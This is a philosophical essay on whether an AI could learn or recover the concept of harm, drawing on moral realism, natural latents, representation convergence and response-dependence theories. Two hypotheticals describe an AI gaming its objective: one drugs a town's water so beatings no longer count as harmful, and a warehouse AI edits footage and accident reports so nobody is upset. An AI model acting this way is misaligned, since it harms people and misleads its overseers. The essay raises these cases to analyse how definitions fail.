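Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that moral facts explain none of our observations. Suppose a physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." We have to assume that there was a proton to explain why the physicist saw the trail. Now suppose someone turns a corner, finds a group of youths setting fire to a cat, and immediately judges that this is wrong. We can explain that reaction by the fire, the cat and the observer's moral outlook, without assuming that the act really was wrong.

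Harman's argument seems to apply directly to a model trained only to predict. Let O be what the observer says, N the nonmoral facts of the scene, S the observer's moral outlook and W the wrongness of the act. Harman's claim amounts to

P(O | *N*, *S*, *W*) = P(O | *N*, *S*)

so W adds nothing once the model has N and S. Training would then push the model to represent the scene and the observer's outlook, but not wrongness. The finished model could predict exactly who would condemn what without representing anything as wrong.

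Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that we often explain things by moral facts, as when we say that Hitler's depravity helps explain what he did. Sturgeon tests such explanations by asking what would have happened if the moral fact had been different. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have done those things. If burning the cat had not been wrong, something else about the scene would have had to be different too, and the observer would probably not have condemned it. Harman objected that this test is too easy, because a property with no effects of its own would pass if it always accompanied a property that had effects.

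That objection matters less for a predictor. A falling barometer doesn't cause storms, but it helps us forecast them, so training could favor a moral category that had no effects of its own. The equation also proves less than it seems to. If we know the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas, knowing its temperature doesn't improve our predictions of what the gas will do, but nobody concludes that gases have no temperature. *Open your eyes* (Roberts, 2014) makes a similar point about color. We could explain why people perceive large composite objects without assuming that they exist, but it doesn't follow that there are none.

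No real model can track every molecule, so it has to use summaries, and harm might be a useful one. Someone who knows only that a person was badly hurt can predict an ambulance, weeks off work and a worried family. If Boyd is right that the things people need come in clusters, a model could use some of them to predict the others. Wrongness is less likely to be a useful summary, because protests seem to depend on whether people believe an act is wrong, whether or not it is. A realist might say that injustice can cause unrest before anyone has called it unjust, but a model could probably predict the unrest from hunger and fear.

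However, the category most useful for prediction may not quite match harm. The best predictor of ambulance calls is injury that needs urgent treatment, which leaves out fraud and humiliation. A model that predicted lawsuits would need a different category, and the two combined might still not match what we mean by harm.

### What capable agents must know

An AI that acts has to know what its actions will do, so it might need more categories than one that only predicts. Richens and colleagues proved that capable agents have world models by showing how to extract one from an agent's choices. Their procedure gives the agent an either-or task made of two incompatible goals. Since the agent is good at achieving goals, the one it pursues reveals which it is more likely to achieve. By varying the goals, the procedure can estimate the probability P that a given action will lead from one state to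 another. If the agent can handle sequences of up to *n* goals, with a failure rate of at most δ compared with the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent performs optimally on sequences of up to 51 goals, the error for an outcome with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand injury as impossible without contradicting the theorem.

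The theorem defines the agent's goals in terms of a given list of states, so it can't show that the agent will have categories that aren't on the list. Suppose the list for a warehouse distinguishes a frightened worker from a calm one. The theorem then assumes that the agent can pursue either state about as well as any agent could, which requires knowing which actions frighten people. If the list covers only parcels and shelves, the theorem implies only that the agent can predict parcels and shelves. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful about the world's transition probabilities can be inferred from the choices of agents that optimize only for the next step, even if those choices are perfect.

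### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most details of a physical system make no difference far away, that a wide range of minds will summarize the rest in the same way, and that many ordinary human concepts are such summaries. If that is right, an AI could arrive at these concepts without anyone listing them.

Wentworth and Lorell give formal conditions under which one agent's concept is sure to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains how the parts are related by means of a latent variable Λ, which is something in the agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

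- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For anyone who knows Λ, one part carries no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂). Either part is enough on its own to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. We can measure it in any small region of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about how the molecules in one region are moving by observing those in another region some distance away.

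Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Mediation means that Bob's latent contains all the information X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's latent is part of that shared information because it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, only natural latents are guaranteed to translate. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent is a function of each only if it satisfies redundancy.

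The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips of the same coin. The two batches nearly always agree, and the average uncertainty about one batch's majority side given the other batch is 0.058 bits. It follows that anyone who knows the bias can determine the majority side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

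The color people see can fail these conditions. Suppose a wall is covered in paint A, B or D, and X₁ and X₂ are spectrometer readings from two patches of it. Under even light, A and B look the same, but D looks different. The type of paint satisfies both conditions, because either reading identifies it, and once we know it, one reading tells us nothing more about the other. The color people see satisfies only redundancy. We can work it out from either reading, but if we know only that the wall is the color of A and B, finding paint A on one patch still tells us that the other patch is A. An AI that modeled the wall to predict the readings would have good reason to represent the paint, but not the color.

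Harm looks similar if we consider one accident at a time. Let X₁ be a hospital record and X₂ the story the patient tells a friend. We can learn from either one that someone was harmed, so harm satisfies redundancy. It fails mediation because, even if we already know that someone was harmed, reading about a broken left arm in the record helps us predict much more of the story. The natural latent is closer to the particular injury.

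Harm is more likely to meet the conditions if we apply them to many cases at once. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a biased die, where the first 500 rolls and the next 500 yield nearly the same estimate of the bias. Perhaps 500 cases of harm would likewise teach an AI the same general facts about pain, fear and recovery as another 500. That depends on whether broken arms, frauds and humiliations have enough in common apart from our reactions to them, which some philosophers deny. The guarantee also requires both agents to make the same predictions about the same observations, but a person and a spectrometer receive different observations.

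### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite studies of neural networks as evidence that different minds converge. The best known, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), proposes that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. One of its arguments is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so general systems have less room to differ.

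Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the pictures that the image model placed closest to it and the captions that the language model placed closest to its caption, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

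They also proved that certain idealized learners converge, but the proof assumes that each type of observation preserves all the information about the underlying event. Human color vision loses some of that information, as when A and B produce the same response in our toy eye, so the proof doesn't apply to the difference between us and an AI with a spectrometer.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the evidence for convergence was an artifact. Common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares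 the overall arrangement of the data, but stayed near 0.85 for overlap between nearest neighbors. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other but not on the distances between them, a position they call the Aristotelian view.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned even the agreement about neighbors. The overlap between an image model's neighbors and a language model's was 0.135 when the neighbors came from about a thousand pictures, but it dropped to 0.008 when they came from 15 million. Among so many pictures, an image model might match a photo of a car to other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to others about the same make. Longer captions increased the overlap, but only up to a point. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently.

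Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction Gröger and colleagues used can itself remove a real trend, because it adjusts the score of whichever pair of layers matches best. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction, so they regard convergence in the overall arrangement as still an open question. They also trace the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the test, since the ten nearest of 15 million pictures are much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand. The test can't be the whole explanation, though, because pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

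If networks share only broad categories, an AI might reliably distinguish an assault from a picnic and still differ from us about whether a prank went too far. That would be some comfort, but these networks are weak evidence about an AI unlike us, because they learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write. Huh and colleagues concede that researchers often try to make AI think like humans, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) adds that convergence is largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions, the kind that matters most here. Networks could also agree with each other without agreeing with us. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that two models could converge on a distinction for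 which humans have no adequate concept, though they don't claim to have found one.

### The premise that realism needs

If harm is a real property, an AI can be right or wrong about it, whatever anyone feels. If the AI's model also keeps enough detail, harm can be recovered from it, but so can every arbitrary grouping of the same facts. To expect an AI to single out harm, a realist must also assume that harm stands out from nearby properties by some standard that doesn't come from human interests. That standard could be Lewis's naturalness, a role in explanation, or the conditions for a natural latent. The evidence from networks gives this assumption some support for broad categories and little for fine distinctions.

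Even a natural property that resembles harm might not be the one we care about. People used to call whales fish, and most accepted the correction when biologists found a better way to group animals. Suppose the most natural property close to our use of "harm" turned out to be loss of bodily function. By the same reasoning, we should accept that humiliation was never harm and that the AI was right to ignore it. Hardly anyone would accept this. We would say that the AI was representing something other than harm, and we would point to how people respond to being humiliated.

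## If harm is defined by human responses, must the AI model humans?

Dispositionalists say that humiliation is harmful, even when it leaves the body unmarked, because it upsets people who go through it or vividly imagine going through it. On this view, harm is an event's power to affect people in a certain way, just as redness is a tomato's power to look a certain way. An AI could have a perfect model of the event and still miss the harm, because whether the event has that power also depends on people.

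### The schema

Johnston coined the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts of this kind, whose correct application depends on how certain subjects would respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives a general form for such accounts:

*x* is F if and only if subjects S would have response R to *x* in conditions C

For "red", S might be people with normal color vision, R an experience of red, and C a clear view in daylight. We could define an event as harmful if and only if normal people would be upset when they fully imagined going through it. This definition is crude, since a painful vaccination would upset people who imagined only the needle. A better version would have them imagine the later effects too, but the crude one will do here.

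A statement of this form can be true without showing what depends on what. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes the act pious, while Socrates thinks they love it because it is already pious. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, draws the same contrast between shapes and colors. A tile is square if and only if it would look square to normal people in normal conditions, but those people are just detecting a shape it already has. It is at least plausible, however, that people's responses determine which things are red.

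The schema becomes empty if we define the subjects and conditions as whichever ones give the right answer. For example, a shape is circular if and only if perfect circle detectors would believe it circular in perfect circle-detecting conditions. This is trivially true, but we could say the same of any property, so it doesn't show that circularity depends on a response. Such a definition would also be useless to an AI. If harmful events are the ones that infallible judges of harm would object to, the AI has to know what is harmful before it can identify the judges.

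Crispin Wright proposed four conditions that a version of the schema must meet before we can conclude that responses settle the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* lists them by name:

- A priority: we can know that the statement is true from understanding its concepts, without doing experiments.
- Substantiality: it describes the subjects and conditions in detail, without any "whatever it takes".
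- Independence: we can find out whether the conditions hold without already knowing which things are F.
- The extremal condition: nothing explains why the statement is a priori better than the idea that responses settle which things are F.

Wright's conditions for judging whether something is red are an attentive viewer with ordinary eyesight and outdoor light, away from shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer day. These conditions don't mention which things are red. Squareness fails the test of a priority because we had to find out from experience that square tiles look square to most people in good light.

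Harm has trouble meeting the independence condition. Suppose we count only the responses of people who have not been brutalized. Brutalizing people harms them, so we would need to know something about harm before we could choose the judges. Wright concluded that moral values belong with neither shapes nor colors.

Sometimes the conditions alter the thing people are supposed to judge. Imagine a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. To judge its color, someone has to turn on the light, and the chameleon then turns green. Under the schema it was never red, because nobody would have seen red in good light. The same problem arises with an abuser who behaves well in front of witnesses. Wright limits the claim to cases where the conditions hold, but then it doesn't cover what happens in the dark. For harm we can do better by asking people to imagine the event instead of watching it, because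 imagining it doesn't change what happens.

In *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, Byrne and Hilbert mention a related case of a yellow face that, like Medusa's, would kill anyone who looked at it and so would never look yellow to anybody. Philosophers usually reply that the face still has the disposition to look yellow, and that "would look yellow" is too simple an account of that disposition.

### Lewis's theory of value

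*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1989) presents one of the best-known such theories, in which values are the things that we would be disposed to value if conditions were ideal.

Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, illustrates this with an unwilling smoker, who desires cigarettes but wants to be rid of the desire, and so doesn't value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as we can. López de Sa takes Lewis's "we" to mean the people disposed to value as the speaker does on the matter in question. We could treat harm as the opposite of a value, something we would want to be averse to once we had fully imagined it.

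The theory connects value with motivation only loosely. People will pursue what is valuable if they belong to the relevant "we", are in ideal conditions, desire as they desire to desire, and have no stronger conflicting desire. Lewis called the connection "multifariously iffy" and thought that nothing less iffy would be credible. An AI probably fails the first condition, because it isn't one of the "we" unless it shares our dispositions. Even if it knew exactly what we value, the theory would give us no reason to expect it to care. The schema may answer the recovery and reference questions, but not the motive question.

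Lewis also conceded that the theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

### A drug in the water

Suppose a drug in a town's water leaves everyone untroubled by cruelty. Victims of beatings still bleed and limp, but nobody minds, including the victims, however vividly they imagine the beatings. Are the beatings still harmful?

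On the plain version of the schema they aren't, because normal people in the town would no longer be upset by them. Many people find this hard to accept. Yates quotes Simon Blackburn on a similar case, in which everyone comes to think it permissible to mistreat animals: "it just means that everyone has deteriorated".

The standard remedy is to rigidify the definition, which means using the responses people actually have now, even when we apply the definition to situations where people have changed. An event is then harmful if and only if people as they actually are would be upset by it. Since actual people haven't taken the drug, the beatings remain harmful.

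Rigidifying works the same way for color. If everyone's eye lenses yellowed overnight the way they do with age, surfaces A and B would stop matching. They would become different colors on the plain version, but on the rigidified version they would still be the same color and only look different. Yates doesn't mind the plain version's result for colors but is less sure about it for moral values.

The choice of version matters a great deal if an AI can change people's responses. Suppose the town has 100 beatings a year, and the AI's goal is to minimize harmful events. It can do nothing, pay for policing that prevents 60 of the beatings, or add the drug. The drug raises the number of beatings to 150 because nobody objects to violence any more. The table shows how many harmful events there would be each year.

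| Definition of "harmful" | Do nothing | Pay for policing | Add the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Rigidified | 100 | 40 | 150 |

Under the plain version, the AI has a reason to drug the town. Even if the drugging itself counts as harmful, because people would be upset to imagine it beforehand, it happens only once. If the town has 1,000 residents and drugging each one counts as one harmful event, drugging and policing produce equal totals after 25 years, because the drug prevents 40 more harmful events a year than policing does.

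Some philosophers accept that values in general would change if our responses did. López de Sa argues that if our sense of humor changed completely, hardly anyone would insist that *The Simpsons* was still funny and that people had just stopped noticing, and thinks we should treat "good" the same way. The comparison seems weaker for harm. It is hard to say how a joke could still be funny once nobody laughs at it, but a victim who limps for life has plainly lost something, however people respond.

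Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, finds a limited role for the plain version. We sometimes judge people from their own point of view and sometimes by the facts of the situation. The responses of drugged people might matter when we ask how much to blame a drugged attacker, but not when we ask what the attacker did to the victim.

Rigidifying protects only against changes that come after someone writes the definition. If the drug had been in everyone's water for a generation by then, "people as they actually are" would be drugged people, and beatings would count as harmless.

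Defining harm by our own responses also brings back the Moral Twin Earth problem. Sean Holland argued that if each planet ties "good" to its own people's responses, the word means different things on the two planets, so their residents can't really disagree. Mark LeBar's reply, which Yates finds promising, is that if the two peoples' difference in temperament justifies their different judgments, it would be chauvinistic to insist that only our responses count. If it doesn't, we needn't worry that they judge differently.

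### Responses that an event merits

John McDowell thinks something is a value because it merits a certain response, and that merely causing the response isn't enough. *Response to Dan López de Sa* (McDowell, 2006) presents this as a difference between values and colors, since we can explain colors in terms of the experiences they cause. On this version, an event is harmful if and only if it merits distress. The beatings in the drugged town are still harmful because they merit distress, even though nobody feels it. The drug has only taken away people's ability to recognize the harm.

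McDowell's version agrees with the rigidified one about the drug, but the two can disagree when people's responses improve. Suppose audiences today laugh at a kind of public ridicule that later generations find cruel. On the rigidified version, the ridicule is harmless if people as they now are wouldn't be upset by it. A defender could reply that today's audiences would be upset if they fully imagined being the target, which may often be true. On McDowell's version, the ridicule can be harmful even where that isn't true. He regards our conception of what is valuable as "a work in progress", so later generations may have learned to respond to something that merited distress all along.

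Merit is hard to define. Suppose someone offers you a thousand dollars to be upset by a harmless remark. You have a reason to be upset, but the remark is still harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* calls this the wrong kind of reason problem. A theory of merit has to separate the reasons that bear on whether an event is harmful from other reasons, and it will be circular if it can describe the relevant reasons only as those that show the event is harmful.

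McDowell first compared values to colors in reply to J. L. Mackie, who argued that objective values would be too strange to exist, because anyone acquainted with them would have to pursue them. *Values vs. secondary qualities* (López de Sa, 2006) poses a dilemma for this reply. If values are dispositions to affect people as they actually are, then values are real, but their connection with motivation is accidental, since the people in the drugged town could contemplate something terrible and have no wish to stop it. McDowell would then have no answer to Mackie. If values instead change whenever people's responses do, the connection with motivation always holds, but the view is hardly realist, because the beatings stop being bad when the drug arrives.

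McDowell answers that Mackie was attacking the idea that values move people who recognize them, not the silly idea that values move people who are blind to them. People who have lost the capacity to recognize cruelty are no counterexample to the first idea. Similarly, the possibility that our eyes might have been insensitive to wavelength doesn't make colors less real.

This answers the dilemma, but it now counts the responses of people with whatever capacities it takes to recognize value. That is close to the empty description that Wright's substantiality condition excludes. McDowell can accept this because he is defending the reality of values, not trying to define them for someone who lacks the concept. But an AI may lack the concept and have to learn it. By modeling people, it could find out what they think merits distress, but those opinions are also responses, and a second drug could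 change them. If merit is something beyond anyone's responses, the AI has to find it in the world by other means, and the realist had no good account of how it would.

### Paint

A drug changes the people who respond. In *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, a short objection in verse, Millgram points out that we can also change what lies between people and the thing they respond to. A coat of paint changes a thing's color by altering how it looks from a distance. If values were like colors, Millgram argues, someone with sufficiently advanced paint could turn evil deeds good. Rigidifying the subjects doesn't help, because these viewers are normal.

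An AI in charge of a warehouse could do something similar by editing the camera footage and rewording the accident reports until nobody who saw them was upset. Lewis's conditions rule this out, because they concern how people would respond if they fully imagined the accident itself. But when someone paints a red fence green, we say that the fence is now green, not that the paint hides its true color. The reply therefore treats the edits as a disguise and the paint as a real change, although the schema gives no reason for the difference.

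The analogy with color seems to fail here. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the symposium where Lewis's theory first appeared, Michael Smith agrees with Lewis that the theory shouldn't depend on a tight analogy between values and colors. Without the analogy, it is clear enough that the AI has to predict how people would respond if they knew what happened, which may be very different from how they do respond.

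### Circularity and a missing explanation

Wright takes the relevant response to be a judgment. An event would then be harmful if and only if normal people would judge it harmful, so the word "harmful" appears on both sides. Byrne and Hilbert argue that this kind of circularity isn't necessarily a fault. "Green is the disposition to look green" isn't trivial, because most philosophers reject the parallel claim that being square is the disposition to look square. But someone who had no idea what green was couldn't learn it from the claim about green.

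Paul Boghossian and David Velleman thought that circularity defeated the definition of red as the disposition to look red. On that definition, to see a fire truck as red is to see it as disposed to look red. That in turn is to see it as disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on forever, so nobody could ever see what color the truck is. Byrne and Hilbert reply that all these phrases pick out the same property, and that we need only see that property to see the truck's color, without working through every description of it.

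The definition may still help an AI that lacks the concept of harm, even though that AI is like the person who has no idea what green is. Yates points out that the second "good" in "good if and only if people would judge it good" is part of a description of what people judge, so it serves to pick out a psychological state. The same is true of "harmful". If an AI could identify that state from its causes and from what people do when they are in it, it could apply the definition without already understanding the word. Defining harm by people's distress, rather than by their judgments of harm, avoids the circularity, but the AI would then have to distinguish distress at harm from, for instance, tears at a sad film.

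Byrne and Hilbert defend dispositionalism against the charge of circularity, but they don't accept the view. They concede that all and only green things might be disposed to look green to some well-calibrated kind of viewer in the right conditions, but they deny that anyone could establish this by reflection alone. They think much of dispositionalism's appeal comes from a mistaken picture of perception, in which we notice a distinctive sensation and infer the object's color from it.

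That picture doesn't fit harm any better. Someone who sees a child's arm break recognizes the harm without having to infer it from a pang of their own. If harm is independent of our distress, people are more like instruments for detecting it, and an AI would have reason to model them just as a navigator has reason to understand a compass. Drugging people would make them worse at detecting harm but wouldn't change what is harmful.

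Johnston's 1992 account kept four of our five core beliefs about color by treating colors as dispositions, but he proposed it as a revision of our concepts. He argued that our ordinary concept of red isn't dispositional. We ordinarily think that tomatoes are disposed to look red to us because they are red. If "red" just meant "disposed to look red to normal people", we would be saying that tomatoes are disposed to look red because they are disposed to look red, which explains nothing. The same objection would apply to "harmful" if people are disposed to be upset by beatings because beatings are harmful.

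Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit replied that we could be asking either of two things. If we ask what gives the tomato its disposition to look red, the answer is something about its surface. If we ask why it looks red on a particular occasion, we can answer that it is disposed to, which is true and not empty. López de Sa thinks we shouldn't expect the missing explanation for values. To explain why certain things amuse people, we would describe how they play on our expectations, without adding that they are funny. Pain and fear likewise seem to explain why beatings upset people without any mention of harm.

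Yates notes that Johnston's argument is about our concepts and leaves open whether the property itself is a disposition. An AI might therefore find harm by looking for the disposition, even if that isn't what "harm" means. Yates is more worried that dispositions may not cause the responses that define them. If they don't, we would be projecting response-dependent properties onto the world instead of detecting them.

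### Harmful for whom?

The schema assumes that normal people respond alike. They may not, which Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls a recurring problem for dispositional theories. If an act is wrong when all the relevant people would disapprove of it and permissible when all would approve, then some acts are neither. Vallentyne finds this tolerable as long as there aren't too many of them. But with eight billion people, almost everything would fall into neither category, because a single indifferent person would stop an event from counting as harmful. We could require only 90 percent of people to be upset, but the schema gives no reason to choose 90 percent over 60.

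Cohen (2009), in *The Red and the Real*, accounts for differences between viewers by treating color as a relation. On this view, called relationalism, a thing is red for a certain viewer in certain circumstances, rather than simply red. Under even light, surfaces A and B are the same color for our toy eye and different colors for the animal with other receptors, and neither viewer is mistaken. Cohen hopes that work on color will also help us understand moral properties.

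If harm were a relation of this kind, events would be harmful only for certain responders in certain circumstances. "Harmful for humans" would mean that human responses are the ones that count, whether or not humans are the victims, so pulling the legs off a live crab could be harmful for humans in this sense. The beatings in the drugged town would be harmful for undrugged humans but not for drugged ones, and there would be no further question of which group was right.

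Peter Railton defends a similar view of goodness, and Yates gives a simplified version of his example. In a future where people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about kinship, Ed shares a taxi with Bill, a stranger, and Ethan, from whom Ed was cloned, though neither Ed nor Ethan knows this. We may feel that Ed should talk to Ethan, but Ed would get more out of talking to Bill, and it seems wrong to let our feelings about kinship determine what is good for Ed. Yates notes a drawback of this view, which is that cruelty to animals would be good for any population that approved of it.

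Under relationalism, an AI can describe everyone's responses accurately, but the instruction "avoid harm" is incomplete until someone specifies whose responses count. If the designers choose the responses of humans as they are now, the AI will treat the drugged town just as it would under the rigidified version.

### What the AI has to keep

On the plain, rigidified and relational versions, an AI can do without harm as a basic unit. If its model includes people and how they respond, it can compute

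harm(*x*) = R(S, *x*, C)

where R is 1 if subjects S would be upset by event *x* in conditions C, and 0 if they wouldn't. Harm is then a recoverable category. To recover "looks the same as B", the AI with a spectrometer needed the receptor weights. To recover harm, it needs a model of people.

On the plain version, the AI has to keep that model up to date, because what is harmful changes as people change. On the rigidified version, it needs only a model of people as they were when the designers fixed the definition. Vallentyne argues that it might not need even that. Suppose we define water as whatever has the same chemical structure as the clear liquid in our rivers. The rivers help us pick out H2O, but water can exist without rivers. Similarly, a rigidified definition uses people's responses to pick out some underlying property of events, and the AI could in principle track that property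 without modeling people.

This is feasible for color, because once we know the toy eye's weights, we can replace the eye with the rule that neighboring bands must add up to 0.6. Nobody has a rule like that for harm. Vallentyne can guarantee a single underlying property only by counting any list of properties joined by "or" as one property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who lists lying, stealing, hoarding, polluting, insulting and many other immoral acts, and asks what they have in common except that we frown on them. If harms are that varied, the AI could never list them all, and it would have to consult its model of people to find out whether a new kind of event was a harm.

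### Finding the humans

To use the formula, the AI must identify humans, their responses and normal conditions in its own ontology. As in Arbital's example of the programmers, a change of world model can make even people hard to identify. Defining harm by human responses mostly replaces the original problem with an easier one, but part of the original problem remains because the AI must still determine what counts as "normal".

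Humans should be the easiest of the three to find. Designers can point to billions of examples, all with very similar genomes and bodies. As with Wentworth and Lorell's die, an AI would learn nearly the same general facts about humans from one group of 500 people as from another, so even an AI with a very different ontology would have reason to represent humans as a kind. Mistakes about borderline cases also do far less damage when the AI is identifying whose responses to average than when it is identifying whom to protect. If it wrongly left a thousand people out of the eight billion whose responses it averaged, the result would hardly change.

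Responses are harder to identify. An AI can easily detect frowns, but actors frown too, so it has to identify the state of being upset. It can't do this by applying the schema again. Yates describes Alex Byrne's objection to a theory on which people believe something if and only if suitable interpreters would attribute that belief to them. The objection is that the theory takes the interpreters' own states of mind for granted, so it can't explain what states of mind are. Similarly, if being upset were a matter of what observers would think, the AI would need to know the observers' thoughts, then what other observers would think about those, and so on in a vicious regress. The regress stops if the AI can identify distress by its causes and effects. For example, injury causes distress, and distress leads people to complain and to avoid whatever caused it. An AI that had to predict what people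 do would probably represent such a state anyway.

Normal conditions are the hardest part of the definition to specify. If "normal" means statistically usual, the AI can measure what is normal, but it can also change it, for example by putting a drug in the water. If "normal" means healthy, undamaged or free from manipulation, the definition of harm already relies on the concept of harm or something close to it. Designers could avoid both problems by listing the conditions in neutral terms, such as people as they were in a given year, awake, sober and in possession of all the facts. But an AI might present all the facts so blandly that nobody was upset. To rule that out, the designers would have to decide which presentations were too bland, and that depends on how upset people ought to be.

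## If value is projected, does anything remain for the AI to refer to?

Projectivists think people add the harm they see in an event. Hume looked for the vice in a murder and found only his own disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism* quotes a later passage in which he explains why the vice still seems to be in the world. He wrote that taste stains natural objects with colors borrowed from our feelings, and so "raises in a manner a new creation". If Hume was right, an AI could model a beating perfectly and find no harm in it, because the beating itself contains none.

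### Color as a quality of the visual field

Boghossian and Velleman, in *Colour as a Secondary Quality* (1989), think color vision literally works this way. Their account relies on the visual field, which is the array of colored areas a person is aware of in seeing, as distinct from the objects seen. If you let your eyes go out of focus, a book looks blurry, but you don't think its edges are fuzzy. The blur belongs to your visual field. After a camera flash, you may see a red spot floating in front of you, and you don't think it is an object either, because it seems to exist only while you see it. Yet the spot has the same red that a fire hydrant seems to have, and anyone who has learned to name the hydrant's color can name the spot's without further teaching. Boghossian and Velleman conclude that redness is a quality of the visual field, which vision wrongly presents as a quality of the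 hydrant.

The spot also counts against dispositionalism as an account of what we see. A spot that seems to exist only in your own visual experience still looks red, but it can't look disposed to appear red to other people, as a hydrant might.

Boghossian and Velleman don't find the mistake surprising. When a pin pricks us, we feel the pain in the finger, not in the pin. Wittgenstein imagined a world in which certain patches on stones and plants hurt anyone who touched them, and thought people there would talk of pain patches as we talk of red patches. In our world, too many different things cause pain for us to see it as a quality of any of them.

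Every statement attributing a color to an external object is therefore false. Boghossian and Velleman accept this and compare such statements to talk of the sun rising. Someone who believes the sun circles the earth will still be right about where shadows fall at noon and where to plant crops. In the same way, false beliefs about color lead to true conclusions about how things will look.

Some false color statements are also more useful than others. How an object looks in daylight is a good guide to how it looks from far away or under colored light, but how it looks in the dark is not, since everything looks black then. That is why we call things by their daylight colors. The convention fails for metamers such as surfaces A and B, because we can't predict how they will look under one light from how they look under another. Boghossian and Velleman think that in such cases people stop being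 sure that the object has one real color.

An AI without a visual field could follow the convention. If it had the receptor weights and a description of daylight, it could work out that hydrants are to be called red, even though its world model contained nothing red outside people's experience. Strictly speaking, "red" would apply to nothing, but the AI could still work out which things are to be called red.

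### False judgments or expressed attitudes

Projection explains what causes a value judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, who sees two youths hurting a cat. She feels disapproval and projects it onto what she sees, and as a result she judges the act impermissible. She doesn't see the impermissibility as she sees the cat's brown fur, so the mechanism can't be quite the one that Boghossian and Velleman describe. Their reasoning also implies that we shouldn't expect to see harm in the things that upset us, because those things are at least as varied as the things that cause pain.

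The story also leaves open what Jane means. She may be describing the act, in which case she is wrong about it, or she may be expressing her disapproval. She may also mean that the act has the power to arouse such feelings, which would be true and would take us back to dispositionalism.

J. L. Mackie is the best-known defender of the first reading, called the error theory. On the usual interpretation, he held that moral judgments attribute objective prescriptions to the world, meaning demands that hold whatever anyone wants, and that these judgments are false because there are no such demands. *Patterns of objectification* points out that Mackie explained the mistake by our "tendency to read our feelings into their objects". *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes the usual interpretation and argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind, but the view is worth testing whether or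 not he held it.

Suppose designers tell an AI to minimize wrong acts, and the AI becomes 99 percent sure of the error theory. If the theory is true, the number of wrong acts is zero whatever the AI does, so its choices depend entirely on the remaining 1 percent, much as a small probability determined the choices of the agent that looked for diamonds in quantum universes. The AI would act on its best guess about what objective prescriptions would require if there were any, and we can't predict that guess. Its model would still include the pain of a beating. According to the error theory, our only mistake is thinking that the pain objectively requires something of everyone.

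In a passage reproduced on *J. L. Mackie*, a page of quotations, Mackie grants that people could go on valuing things just the same whether or not there are objective values. But he insists that a world with objective values would still differ from one without them, because only the first would contain something to back up our concern for things.

Simon Blackburn agrees that the world contains no values, but denies that ordinary moral talk is mistaken. He thinks that someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing an attitude, something like "Stealing: boo!" His quasi-realism holds that people who talk this way can still earn the right to speak of moral truth. *Projection and Truth in Ethics* (McDowell, 1988) explains how. Sensibilities are tendencies to form certain attitudes in certain situations, and we approve or disapprove of them and argue about them. A sensibility may fail because it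 is inconsistent, or because it undermines the social order and cooperation that moral talk helps to secure. A moral judgment is true if the sensibility behind it survives this criticism. Tastes in ice cream don't face this criticism, so we don't call them true.

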